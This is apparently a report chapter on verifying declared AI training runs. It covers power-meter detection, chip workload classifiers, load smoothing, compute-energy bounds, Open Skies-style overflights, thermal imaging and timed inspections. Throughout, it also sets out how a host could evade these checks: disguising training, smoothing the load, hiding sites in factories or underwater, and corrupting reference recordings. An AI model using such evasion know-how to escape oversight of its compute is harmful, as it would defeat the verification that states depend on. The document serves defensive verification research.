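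Other periodic loads can trigger the test. Putting a long list of evaluation questions to a finished model can keep many chips repeating the same steps together, and scientific computing may contain loops of about the right length. The equipment can also produce a rhythm of its own. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power-management system caused a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review, describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation that came from an area with many data centres and lasted about two hours. Backup power units at one facility had caused it. That oscillation is too fast to be mistaken for training, but it shows that backup equipment can add a regular pattern to a site's load.

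A site could also train a model without producing a clear cadence. The test covers only runs whose chips work in step at a frequency within its search band. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may make this kind of detection ineffective. Reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference, could also be hard to detect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge.

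The study leaves out loads that imitate the rhythm of training without producing a model, because they would not help a host hide a training run. But a host could use them to exaggerate its progress, and a good imitation would pass the test as real training.

### Measurements on single chips

Experiments on real chips have identified workloads with high accuracy, using instruments much closer to the computing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. In each, the chip trained or ran one of 17 openly available language models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, sorted the recordings into training, inference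 and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time, even though the language models in the test were missing from its examples.

The clearest sign of training in these recordings was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Power drops because this step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and involves little arithmetic. Inference doesn't include this step because the parameters stay fixed.

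In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply to software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, so they needed no probe. From 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier learned to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. When they left one chip model out of the examples it learned from, its accuracy on undisguised work from that model stayed above 99%.

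These nine readings provide more information than a site's power meter could, but an operator could falsify them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the hardware protects and signs the readings.

Both classifiers need examples of training. The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) needs only recordings of the work the operator has declared, and it flags anything that looks different. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The reference recordings covered the declared work, which was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. On a separate test day, the chip also ran undeclared training in the middle of declared inference, in episodes lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds.

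It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of that time was idle and less than half an hour was inference. That is too little to rule out a rate of six false alarms per hour of inference.

An alarm from this monitor means that the work is undeclared, but not that it is training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also responded the same way to real training and to a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update.

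The method depends on an accurate reference. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for almost all the idle time on the test day, so an observer would have noticed the mistake. It was worse if training took place while the reference was being recorded, because the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms. An observer can check for this by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the alarm goes off, but some monitors with corrupted references passed that check and still missed other training. The observer therefore has to control the recording, which would require a site visit. One session may not be enough, since a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

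For a declared training run, the observer could reverse this method by using training as the reference. The monitor would then raise an alarm if the chips stopped doing the kind of work the host had announced. This would extend Kimpson's design, which he tested only with inference and idle time as the declared work.

In these studies, deliberate concealment makes training harder to detect, but it also slows training or requires extra computing. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised work. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguises slowed training by 28–69%. In the site simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs were still caught within a day. In small-scale training, the disguises that worked best against the test needed 93–267% more computing to reach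 the same result. A host that has announced a run and wants to be believed has little reason to accept these losses at the declared site.

### From one chip to a whole site

| Study | Position of the instrument | Readings per second | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 10 million | Measured |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | About 200,000 | Measured |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chips, up to eight at a time | 1 | Measured |
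| Kimpson and colleagues | Electricity supply of a whole site | 20, reduced to find the minimum | Simulated |

Accuracy of 97% at one chip does not imply similar accuracy at the site meter, because much of the information never reaches it. A chip can change its power within microseconds. But its power supply smooths the current it takes in, so changes in the load of a whole facility take at least about 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. Gargiulo and Kulp found useful patterns at frequencies up to about 20,000 Hz, nearly all of them far too fast to reach the meter. The two methods also rely on different parts of the signal, since their probe does not respond directly below 34 Hz and the site test searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

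The site meter also combines the power used by thousands of chips doing different jobs, along with cooling and other equipment, whereas a probe on one cable measures a single chip.

In one respect, training should be easier to recognize from a site's power readings than from a single chip's. A single chip has no other chips to exchange results with, so it lacks the phase in which power drops most. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the cadence changed its power by only about 0.4%, compared with the drop of about 30% in the site model. They conclude that a single chip's readings are a poor substitute for a site meter's. Chip results, whether high accuracy or a faint cadence, are therefore only weak evidence about whether the test would work at a site.

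No one has measured the shared power supply of many real chips during a training run. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do so but do not yet have the hardware. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that power readings could be used to identify training at a whole site remains a prediction, although the large power swings that grid companies complain about make it plausible.

### When the operator smooths the load

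Those complaints also give honest operators a reason to remove the cadence. Nvidia says that generators can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and that repeated swings could cause resonance and stress equipment. Grid companies have started to set limits. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, an American utility, caps fluctuations at a data centre's grid connection at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes the entire training cadence. The utility applies the cap to narrow frequency bands, so it does not directly limit the total swing, but a site that swings by 36 MW every second would probably exceed it.

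Operators can smooth the load at several points. Settings on Nvidia's GB200 chips limit how fast power can rise, keep it above a minimum level and delay its fall when work stops. Mughees and colleagues describe capacitor-based storage inside the racks that absorbs swings lasting from milliseconds to seconds before they reach the rest of the building. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that can deliver up to 10 kW from such storage, with parts costing $3,500. The prototype works with any training program without software changes. Larger batteries can serve a whole building.

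Some of this equipment would leave enough of the cadence to detect. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites research finding that one type of battery system can offset only 40–60% of the fluctuations, depending on grid conditions. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the signal in a narrow band around the cadence lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the signal around 1.0–1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but accept that such storage would erase the cadence at the meter.

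A missing cadence is therefore poor evidence that a host has lied about a run. A smooth power reading could come from inference or from a training site that complies with its utility's rules. If the host installed smoothing equipment halfway through a run, the cadence might fade or vanish while training continued.

An observer can get around some of this by measuring power between the storage and the chips, where it hasn't yet been smoothed. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because storage that cancels the cadence has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm. Either is fairly simple if the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the storage is inside each rack, the meters have to be there too. A host that would accept a meter on the building might well refuse hundreds of them next to its chips, where emissions can also reveal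 details of a model's design.

### How much computing took place

Even a clear cadence in the power readings does not show how much training a site is doing. The simulated site test detected training runs that used a fifth of the power for AI work as reliably as runs that used nine tenths. An observer has to estimate the amount from the site's total energy use by converting megawatts to operations, and that conversion is much less certain if the observer does not trust the host.

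Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine this problem separately from detection. They start from a simple equation:

*P = rF + P₀*

Here *P* is the power in watts, *F* the number of operations per second, and *r* the energy each operation takes. *P₀* is the power that does not go into operations, such as cooling and the draw of an idle chip. A meter measures only *P*, and the observer cannot calculate *F* from that alone because *r* and *P₀* both vary.

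A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and operations counted as equal can switch very different numbers of transistors. In tests on an A100, number format made the most difference, with 32-bit operations using about 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones. The values of the numbers changed energy use by a factor of almost two, since multiplying zeros switches few transistors. Fetching data from a more distant part of memory added about 4% in this test, but would add more in work that fetches more data per calculation. The researchers could not vary the chip's voltage, but they estimate that it accounts for another factor of about 1.5.

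Even with the number format fixed at 16 bits, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A chip using 220 watts above *P₀* could be performing 200 trillion operations a second at the lower energy per operation or 100 trillion at the higher one, and even a perfect meter would give the same reading for both.

*P₀* varies too. The same A100 drew 63 watts when cold and idle, and up to 96 watts just after heavy work.

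The researchers then ask how much undeclared computing this uncertainty could conceal. The host declares some work, and the observer has to accept any energy total that honest work of that size might have needed. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have gone into something else. The energy limit on undeclared operations is:

*(range of r × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation*

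Undeclared work also needs spare time on the chip. A chip with little declared work has plenty of spare time but little uncertain energy for undeclared work to use, while a fully occupied chip has no spare time. The worst case lies between the two, when declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty in *r* then allows undeclared work equal to 0.90 of that capacity, and the uncertainty in *P₀* allows another 0.26. The total is 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. It can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can process at twice the speed.

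This is an upper limit that may be impossible to reach in practice, because it sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once. In an experiment, the researchers fitted in undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work might have used. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The limit of 1.16 assumes that the observer has confirmed the number format and knows that the declared work took place. If the observer also repeats that work on its own chips to measure the energy it takes, the limit falls to 0.34, but only if the observer knows the clock speed of the host's chips. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one the limit stays at about 1. The limit falls further, to 0.071, if the observer assumes that any undeclared work resembles the parts of a real language model that the researchers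 measured, instead of the arithmetic that uses the least energy on the chip. If the chip is also warm and in use throughout, the limit falls to its lowest value, 0.059.

A limit of 0.059 would be useful under a treaty that capped training, because undeclared work could use no more than about 6% of the chip's capacity. A limit of 1.16 would hardly restrict the host. A host that shares only power readings, with no account of the work behind them, does not meet the conditions for even the higher limit.

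An observer who is only checking whether a declared run is roughly as large as announced can tolerate more error, but faces the same uncertainty in *r*. Smoothing may add to that uncertainty, because a setting that keeps a chip's power above a minimum level uses electricity without adding useful computing.

All these limits apply to a single A100. Newer chips will have different values of *r*, and a site meter also records power supply losses and changes in cooling, which widen the range of *P₀*. Multiplying the single-chip result by the number of chips would not give a valid limit for a site, because the host can divide the declared work among its chips in many ways, and each affects what the total could conceal differently. How to calculate a limit for a whole site remains an open question.

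## Permitted overflights on the Open Skies model

Power meters cannot detect gas turbines that the host has left unmetered. Someone has to look at the site to find them, and the least intrusive way to look is from the air. Rival states agreed to such flights in March 1992, when members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the *Treaty on Open Skies*, which let each of them fly over the others and take photographs. It took effect in January 2002, nearly half a century after President Eisenhower first proposed the idea to the Soviet Union.

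### How the treaty works

Every member must accept a set number of flights a year, called its passive quota, and may make no more flights than that itself. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for countries such as Germany and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. No single rival can use more than half of a member's quota. In the first distribution, the United States was allotted eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and those two were allotted four over the United States.

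The observing state must announce its arrival at least 72 hours ahead, but it can withhold its route until it lands. The flight can start 24 hours after it hands over the route. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. If they still disagree after eight hours, the observer can cancel the flight without it counting against its quota. The host therefore knows about four days ahead that a flight is coming, and one day ahead which places it will cross.

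The route may pass over any point in the country, including airspace the host has marked as hazardous. The aircraft must fly directly from one point to the next and may not circle. It must be unarmed, and the host can insist on supplying it. Resolution may be no finer than 30 cm for cameras and video, 50 cm for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. All sensors must be models that every member can buy, and other members can help certify them. The aircraft may not carry equipment for recording radio or other electronic signals, apart from what it and its agreed sensors need to operate.

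If the observer brings the aircraft, the host can put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor for each sensor control station. Nobody may transmit images during the flight. After landing, both sides watch the film being sealed. If the aircraft carried duplicate cameras, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which of the two original negatives to keep. Every other member can request copies.

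Under the Open Skies treaty, the host can prohibit a flight for safety reasons, because it breaks the treaty's rules, or because its crew arrives more than 24 hours late, although people often describe flight safety as the only ground. The host can also propose changes to the route because of dangerous weather, an unusable airfield or a plan that does not follow the rules. Secrecy is not a valid reason. A host that prohibits a flight must state the facts at once and send every member a written explanation within seven days.

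### More than 1,500 flights, and two withdrawals

By 2020 the treaty's members had made more than 1,500 flights. Their disputes were mostly about routes. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km, which made it hard to cover the whole area in one flight. Russia said a long Polish flight had disrupted civil air traffic. Russia also kept aircraft 10 km away from Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty requires that distance from the borders of non-member states, and Russia, unlike the other members, recognised the two regions as states. The United States retaliated in 2017 with limits that included one on flights over Hawaii. In 2019 Russia refused to allow part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, citing safety.

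A host that wanted to protect a data centre could find similar reasons to object to a flight. Many data centres in Northern Virginia are close to Washington Dulles airport, so an objection about air traffic would sound reasonable, even though the treaty gives observation flights priority over regular traffic.

Another dispute concerned the cameras. The treaty specified black-and-white film, and members later agreed on rules for digital sensors. When Russia asked in 2016 to use digital cameras over the United States, senior American military and intelligence officials objected. The 30 cm limit still applied, but digital images are easier to enhance, combine and search. In September 2018 the United States declined to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but reversed the decision within weeks. An AI agreement would face this problem from the start, because the observer would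 use software to analyse the images, and a limit on their sharpness would not restrict what the observer could work out from years of recordings.

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and had left by 22 November. American officials also feared that Russia was using the images to choose military targets. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to the Americans. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left on 18 December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members.

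### Adapting the rules to data centres

There appears to be no published design for an AI version of Open Skies, so the adaptations below are extrapolations from the treaty.

Open Skies was useful partly because armies move. A flight could show whether tanks had left their base or troops were gathering near a border, so the right to fly anywhere mattered. Declared data centres stay at known addresses, so an observer can plan a route over several of them in one flight. Four days' notice would not help the host hide a building or a row of cooling towers.

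Advance notice of a flight matters much more if the observer wants to know what the equipment is doing. Suppose a host claims to be training a model at 150 MW while its chips sit idle at 30 MW. It would have to use the extra 120 MW for all 100 days of the claimed run to fool a continuous power meter. If it knew the date of a flight, it could fool a thermal camera by running pointless work for that day alone, which takes 1% as much electricity, and it could do this for every flight.

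Shorter notice would make this pretence harder to maintain. Since the sites are fixed, the two sides could agree on safe routes to each in advance. The observer would still announce its arrival three days ahead, but would choose the site only an hour or two before take-off. The host would then have to keep up the pretence at every declared site until the aircraft left.

An annual quota also fits badly, because a training run lasts months and a developer may not start one every year. A quota for each declared run would make more sense. The observer might get one flight shortly before the run, one at a time of its choosing during the run, and one after it ends. Four runs a year would then require 12 flights, the same as Germany's quota under the treaty. The flights before and after would show how warm the roof is when the chips are idle, which the observer needs to know to interpret a warm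 roof during the run.

Most of the sites observed would belong to companies, but a government controls its airspace and can admit a foreign aircraft without asking the landowners below. The companies' sites would then be exposed to more than the observing state, because Open Skies lets every member obtain the images. An AI agreement could restrict copies to the host and the observer, and require the sensors to stay covered except near declared sites. The treaty already has a similar rule for flights over several allied countries, which requires the crew to switch off the sensors between the agreed stretches. Under such a rule, though, the flights could not find undeclared sites.

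Some rules could stay almost unchanged. The host would still put monitors on board, and the ban on recording electronic signals would be at least as important over a building full of valuable chips. The infrared rules would need more revision. The treaty barred infrared scanners until the end of 2005 unless both sides agreed to them, but the parties to an AI agreement would want them immediately. Hosts already have to provide targets for checking the sensors, which for thermal cameras could be plates heated to known temperatures.

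### What photographs and heat can reveal

According to *Methodology*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres, three features together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The table combines these with features from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its entries on heat are less certain because they rest mainly on a satellite company's claims and on inference.

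| Feature | In a photograph | In a thermal image |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The stage of the work, and sometimes the planned rows of racks | Little |
| Cooling plant | Type, number and size of the units | Which units are working |
| Substation | Number and size of the transformers | Whether they carry a load |
| Turbines and generators | Number and type | Which ones are hot |
| Chips and the model | Nothing | Nothing |

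Photographs can also be used to make a rough estimate of power. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. The method is not always that accurate. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once wrongly calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

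Even a correct estimate gives only the capacity of the equipment, and average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite photograph cannot show how fast the fans are turning. Video from an aircraft might show whether the largest fans are moving, although nobody seems to have tested this for an AI agreement.

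Thermal images come closer to showing activity, but there is little published evidence. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company says that the image distinguishes working chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones, and promotes the technique as a "near-real-time" view. The image was probably about two years old by then, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The site was a cryptocurrency mine, and the heat alone would not have shown that its 700 MW load had nothing to do with AI.

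SatVu also offers to detect when a new data centre starts working (*Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*). This seems plausible, since a cold building that becomes warm and stays warm is probably in use, but the claim comes from the company selling the service. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose, which suggests that low-altitude images can add useful information even for analysts who buy high-resolution satellite pictures. No published test seems to compare the heat in an image with simultaneous readings from a data centre's meter.

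Such a test would matter because a thermal camera records surface temperatures, not how much heat the site gives off. A cooling tower that evaporates water can remove a lot of heat without getting very hot. Sunshine also warms roofs, so night flights would usually be better. An observer could reasonably conclude that half the cooling units were working, but would have much more trouble telling 100 MW from 130 MW.

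Shared power readings would measure the load far more accurately than thermal images would, so the images may be most useful for finding hot turbines that have no meter.

### What satellites already show

The Federation of American Scientists used a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, to test what satellite pictures can add to public announcements. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun on the 100 MW site, and pictures from the same week confirmed it. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but ordinary satellite pictures were enough to cast doubt on its claim, and they could do the same for a host that exaggerates its progress.

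In the other case, aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35 temporary gas turbines at the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Local officials had offered permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite could have found the 35 turbines too. The flight was useful because someone decided to count the turbines at that site.

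Satellites can detect some generators at work. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, a newer and larger site. The instrument covers the contiguous United States every hour, but each pixel is 2 by 4.5 km. The plant is about 1.5 km from the data centre, so an observer has to know that the two are connected. The method also works only if the site burns its own gas.

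There is a strong case that permitted flights would add little to what commercial satellites already provide. Anyone can buy satellite pictures with a resolution of about 30 cm, the same figure as the treaty's limit for cameras. The treaty's cameras would still be slightly sharper, because the treaty defines resolution as the smallest gap between two objects that an image can separate, while satellite companies usually quote the width of a pixel. Satellites also photograph sites without advance notice. Their pictures start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars.

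Public researchers have already learned a lot from such pictures. Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, and Epoch estimates that it includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies can presumably learn more. In the United States, where most of these sites are, researchers can also consult building and air-quality permits. Under an equal quota of flights, China might therefore learn very little from flying over a well-documented American site, while the United States could learn more from flying over a less documented Chinese one.

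Supporters of overflights could reply that rivals need images they both accept. A government that publishes its own satellite picture may be accused of forgery, or it may withhold the picture for fear of revealing what its satellites can do. Under the Open Skies rules, both sides inspect the camera, watch the flight and keep a copy of the same recording. This would help settle a dispute in front of other countries. It matters less for the observer's private judgement, because the observer already trusts its own satellites.

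Overflights also help states that lack good satellites. The United States and China both have plenty, so this is a weak reason for a bilateral agreement. It would be a stronger reason for a wider agreement in which other states wanted to gather their own evidence rather than depend on an American or Chinese supplier.

The treaty deliberately removes much of the advantage of flying lower than a satellite, because an aircraft must fly higher if its camera would otherwise be too sharp. Aircraft can still take useful slanted views and sometimes fly under cloud that blocks a satellite. The clearest gain is in infrared. The treaty allows a resolution of 50 cm, roughly seven times finer than SatVu's 3.5 metres and perhaps enough to distinguish parts of a cooling unit that SatVu would show as a few warm pixels. Older public satellites produce much coarser images. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality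 team, has explored thermal images of an Atlanta data centre from Landsat 8, whose thermal pixels are about 100 metres wide. A building large enough for 10,000 H100s could fill just a fifth of one pixel.

The observer can also choose when to fly, such as on a cold night or the day after a declared run begins. A commercial customer can request a satellite picture for a certain date, but clouds or the satellite's orbit may prevent it. Choosing the time of a flight gives no advantage if the host knows the time and place a day ahead and can adjust the load. Optical flights over declared sites look hard to justify for two states with good satellites. Infrared flights at short notice look easier to justify, although someone should first test them at a site with a reliable meter.

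### Looking for a site the host has not declared

Suppose the host honestly declares one data centre but also trains a model on 50,000 H100s in a converted factory elsewhere. The hidden chips would draw about 50 MW. The world could have enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

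An aircraft would search slowly. Under the treaty, cameras can cover up to 50 km on each side of the flight path, so a 5,000 km flight would take in at most 500,000 square kilometres, about a twentieth of the United States or China. The outer parts of the images would also be much less detailed. Satellites can search a whole country repeatedly. The 10 MW limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give for satellite detection comes from a single program by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample of pictures and missed all four smaller ones. Clymer did not test deliberate concealment. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres without already knowing where they are.

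The flight becomes more useful once satellite images, grid records or an informant have given the observer reason to suspect the factory. A low, slanted view might reveal new cooling equipment under an open-sided roof, or hot exhaust from a building that is supposed to be empty. The observer could plan a route past a dozen other places so that the host would not know which one was under suspicion. But the host would still see that the route passed the factory, so it could pause the work for six hours, 0.25% of a 100-day run, and let the outdoor equipment cool.

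A host could also put the data center inside a working smelter or chemical plant, where 50 MW of extra heat might not look strange. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider ordinary industrial buildings the easiest disguise, since equipment and staff can arrive without attracting attention. The images could give the observer a reason to ask for an inspection, but they could not show what was inside. Baker and colleagues likewise see satellite and aerial images as most useful when inspectors can follow them up.

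Underwater data centres would be even harder to detect from the air once they were operating. Teague and colleagues examined a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, drawing 150–200 MW at a depth of about 35 metres. They calculate that a current of just 0.17 metres per second would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. A higher-resolution infrared camera would not help, because the warm patch would be too faint. The cable-laying ships and repeated maintenance would be much easier to notice. The need for maintenance would also make the site a bad place to train a model, so a host that wanted to hide training would probably prefer the factory.

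Overflights therefore fail as a general search for undeclared sites. They might still discourage the simplest kind of cheating, in which a host builds an ordinary data centre with rows of cooling towers without declaring or disguising it. That benefit is small if satellites would find such a site anyway. It disappears if the agreement allows sensors to operate only over declared sites, the restriction companies would be most likely to request.

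### Displays on request

Arms control also offers a way to use images without foreign aircraft. START limited mobile missile launchers, which normally sat under roofs where satellites could not count them, so each side could ask the other to display some of them in the open. For road-mobile launchers, the host had to open the shelter roofs and either park the launchers beside the shelters or move them halfway out, without camouflage. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make seven requests a year, counting those for bombers and rail-mobile launchers, with no more than two for the same base.

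The host helped the rival's satellites see better, but the rival chose the place and time. An AI version might work as follows, though nobody seems to have proposed it. The observer names a declared data centre. Within 12 hours, the host removes any covers from the outdoor cooling plant and generators and parks mobile turbines in the open. The host also pauses the chips for three hours, starting at an hour the observer picks, and a thermal satellite or a permitted aircraft takes images before and during the pause.

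If most of the cooling plant went cold during a pause and then warmed up again, the observer would know that the heat came from equipment the host could switch off, and roughly how much of the site it served. The observer would also see whether some turbines kept running at high power when the declared work had supposedly stopped. Like the one-hour pause before a declared start, these pauses would not show what the chips were computing. Seven of them would take up less than 1% of a 100-day run.

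The comparison with START fails because a host cannot put AI chips on display as it could missile launchers. START limited the launchers themselves, so satellites could count them once they stood in the open. Chips have to stay indoors, connected to power and cooling, so a display could show only the equipment that serves them.

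## Site visits timed to declared training runs

An observer who wants to check the chips directly has to send inspectors inside. In a timed visit, the host admits them shortly before a declared training run starts, once while it is under way and again after it ends. Each time, the inspectors compare the site with the host's declaration.

Outsiders can also enter a data centre on other terms:

| Form of access | Who picks the date | How long outsiders stay | What they look for |
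|---|---|---|---|
| Timed visit | Both sides, from the run's schedule | A few days at a time | Differences between the declared run and the real one |
| Surprise inspection | The observer | A day or so | Things the host has not declared |
| Continuous monitoring | Nobody, since it never stops | Months or years, through cameras, sensors or resident staff | Any change at the site |
| Evaluator embedded in a company | The company or its regulator | Months | What the model can do, and how the company handles it |

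A surprise inspection works because the host has little time to hide anything. A timed visit gives up most of that advantage, but the host may be more willing to agree to one because it can prepare for the visitors and keep foreigners out for the rest of the run.

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for timed visits, so the one below is extrapolated from published inspection proposals and arms-control practice. It uses the earlier example of a run on 100,000 H100s that begins on 1 March, lasts three months and draws about 130 MW.

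### Before the run: counting chips and recording reference readings

About a week before the start, the host gives the visitors a list of its chips, with each chip's identifier and position. Nuclear plants already send similar itemised lists of their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the lists with what they find. Krawec (2026) describes this practice in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and suggests that data centres could list their chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in the same way.

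With eight chips to a server, the site has 12,500 servers. Checking each one for five minutes would take more than 1,000 hours, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors confirm the presence of a random sample. If a tenth of the declared servers were missing or fake, a sample of 45 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. If only one server in a hundred were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a gap, but a gap that small hardly matters to a state that just wants to know the rough size of the run.

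The visitors should take a sample of servers from the list and look for them in the hall, to detect missing chips. To detect chips the host has left out, they should also sample places in the hall and check that the servers there are on the list. The visitors can also compare the site's power draw with what the declared chips should use, but Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult if the site mixes older chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

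A label with a serial number proves little, because the host can print labels. Scher and Thiergart would prefer identifiers built into the chip, such as a secret key, though they doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a state. Without such identifiers, visitors could choose a server at random, have the operator unplug its network cable so that it can't use other machines, and time it on a calculation they brought with them. An older chip relabelled as a newer one would take too long to finish the calculation.

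The visitors then record reference readings from the site's power meter while the operator spends one hour each leaving the chips idle, running the declared training program, and serving simulated customers. These three hours would equal 0.14% of the run's length. Scher and Thiergart propose a related method for inference, in which an inspector reads the code while measuring the power it draws, and afterwards needs only the power readings to check that the same work continues.

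After this visit, the observer knows roughly how many chips of each type are at the site and how much power they draw when idle and when busy. The observer still has to trust that the host will use the demonstrated program in March, since a host that corrupts this reference can make later checks unreliable. Reading the code would help, but Scher and Thiergart think a government might by then guard it as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

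### During the run: a pause and a restart

For the mid-run visit, the observer could name any day in April and give 24 hours' notice. The visitors would check another random sample of servers, read the sealed meter, and compare its reading with those the observer has been receiving remotely. A load near 130 MW would match the declaration.

The operator then pauses the run, first saving a copy of the model, as developers regularly do during training so that they lose little work in a crash. The load should fall to about 30 MW within seconds. A power meter would also show this drop, but people in the hall can see where it happens. They can walk along the racks with a hand-held thermal camera and check that the servers they counted are the ones cooling down. If the drop came from a bank of electric heaters in the next building, the camera would show no change in the racks.

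After an hour, the operator restarts the run from the saved copy. The power draw should return to 130 MW, with the same one-second cycle as before.

Visitors could learn more by stopping only part of the site. They would pick one row of racks by rolling dice, and the operator would switch it off without warning the staff who manage the run. Because chips in ordinary large-scale training wait for each other, the other rows should fall to lower power almost at once, whereas racks doing separate pointless jobs would carry on. This test looks promising, but nobody appears to have tried it for this purpose. Some real training runs would fail it because the software can drop a faulty server and continue with the rest. A host could also program its pointless jobs to stop together.

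If everything goes well, the observer learns that the counted chips are working together on one large job that resembles the reference, but it has to take the host's word for what the job is. A control screen may show the model's errors falling week by week, but any program can draw such a graph. The observer also cannot tell whether the restarted job is the one that stopped.

### After the run: has the cluster moved on?

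In June the visitors return to check that the chips have switched from training to serving customers. If they have, the power load should rise and fall over the day, the one-second cycle should be gone, and switching off a row of racks should no longer disturb the other rows.

The visitors also repeat the count. If 30,000 chips have left the building since April, the host may be using them to continue the work elsewhere. Some identifiers will have changed for innocent reasons, because operators have to replace faulty chips. The host should keep the removed chips until the visitors have seen them.

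This last visit provides the weakest evidence of the three. It can confirm that one large job has stopped, but the observer must rely on the host's claim that the run finished as planned. The new work may also include further training of the same model on a smaller share of the chips.

### How soon inspectors could start

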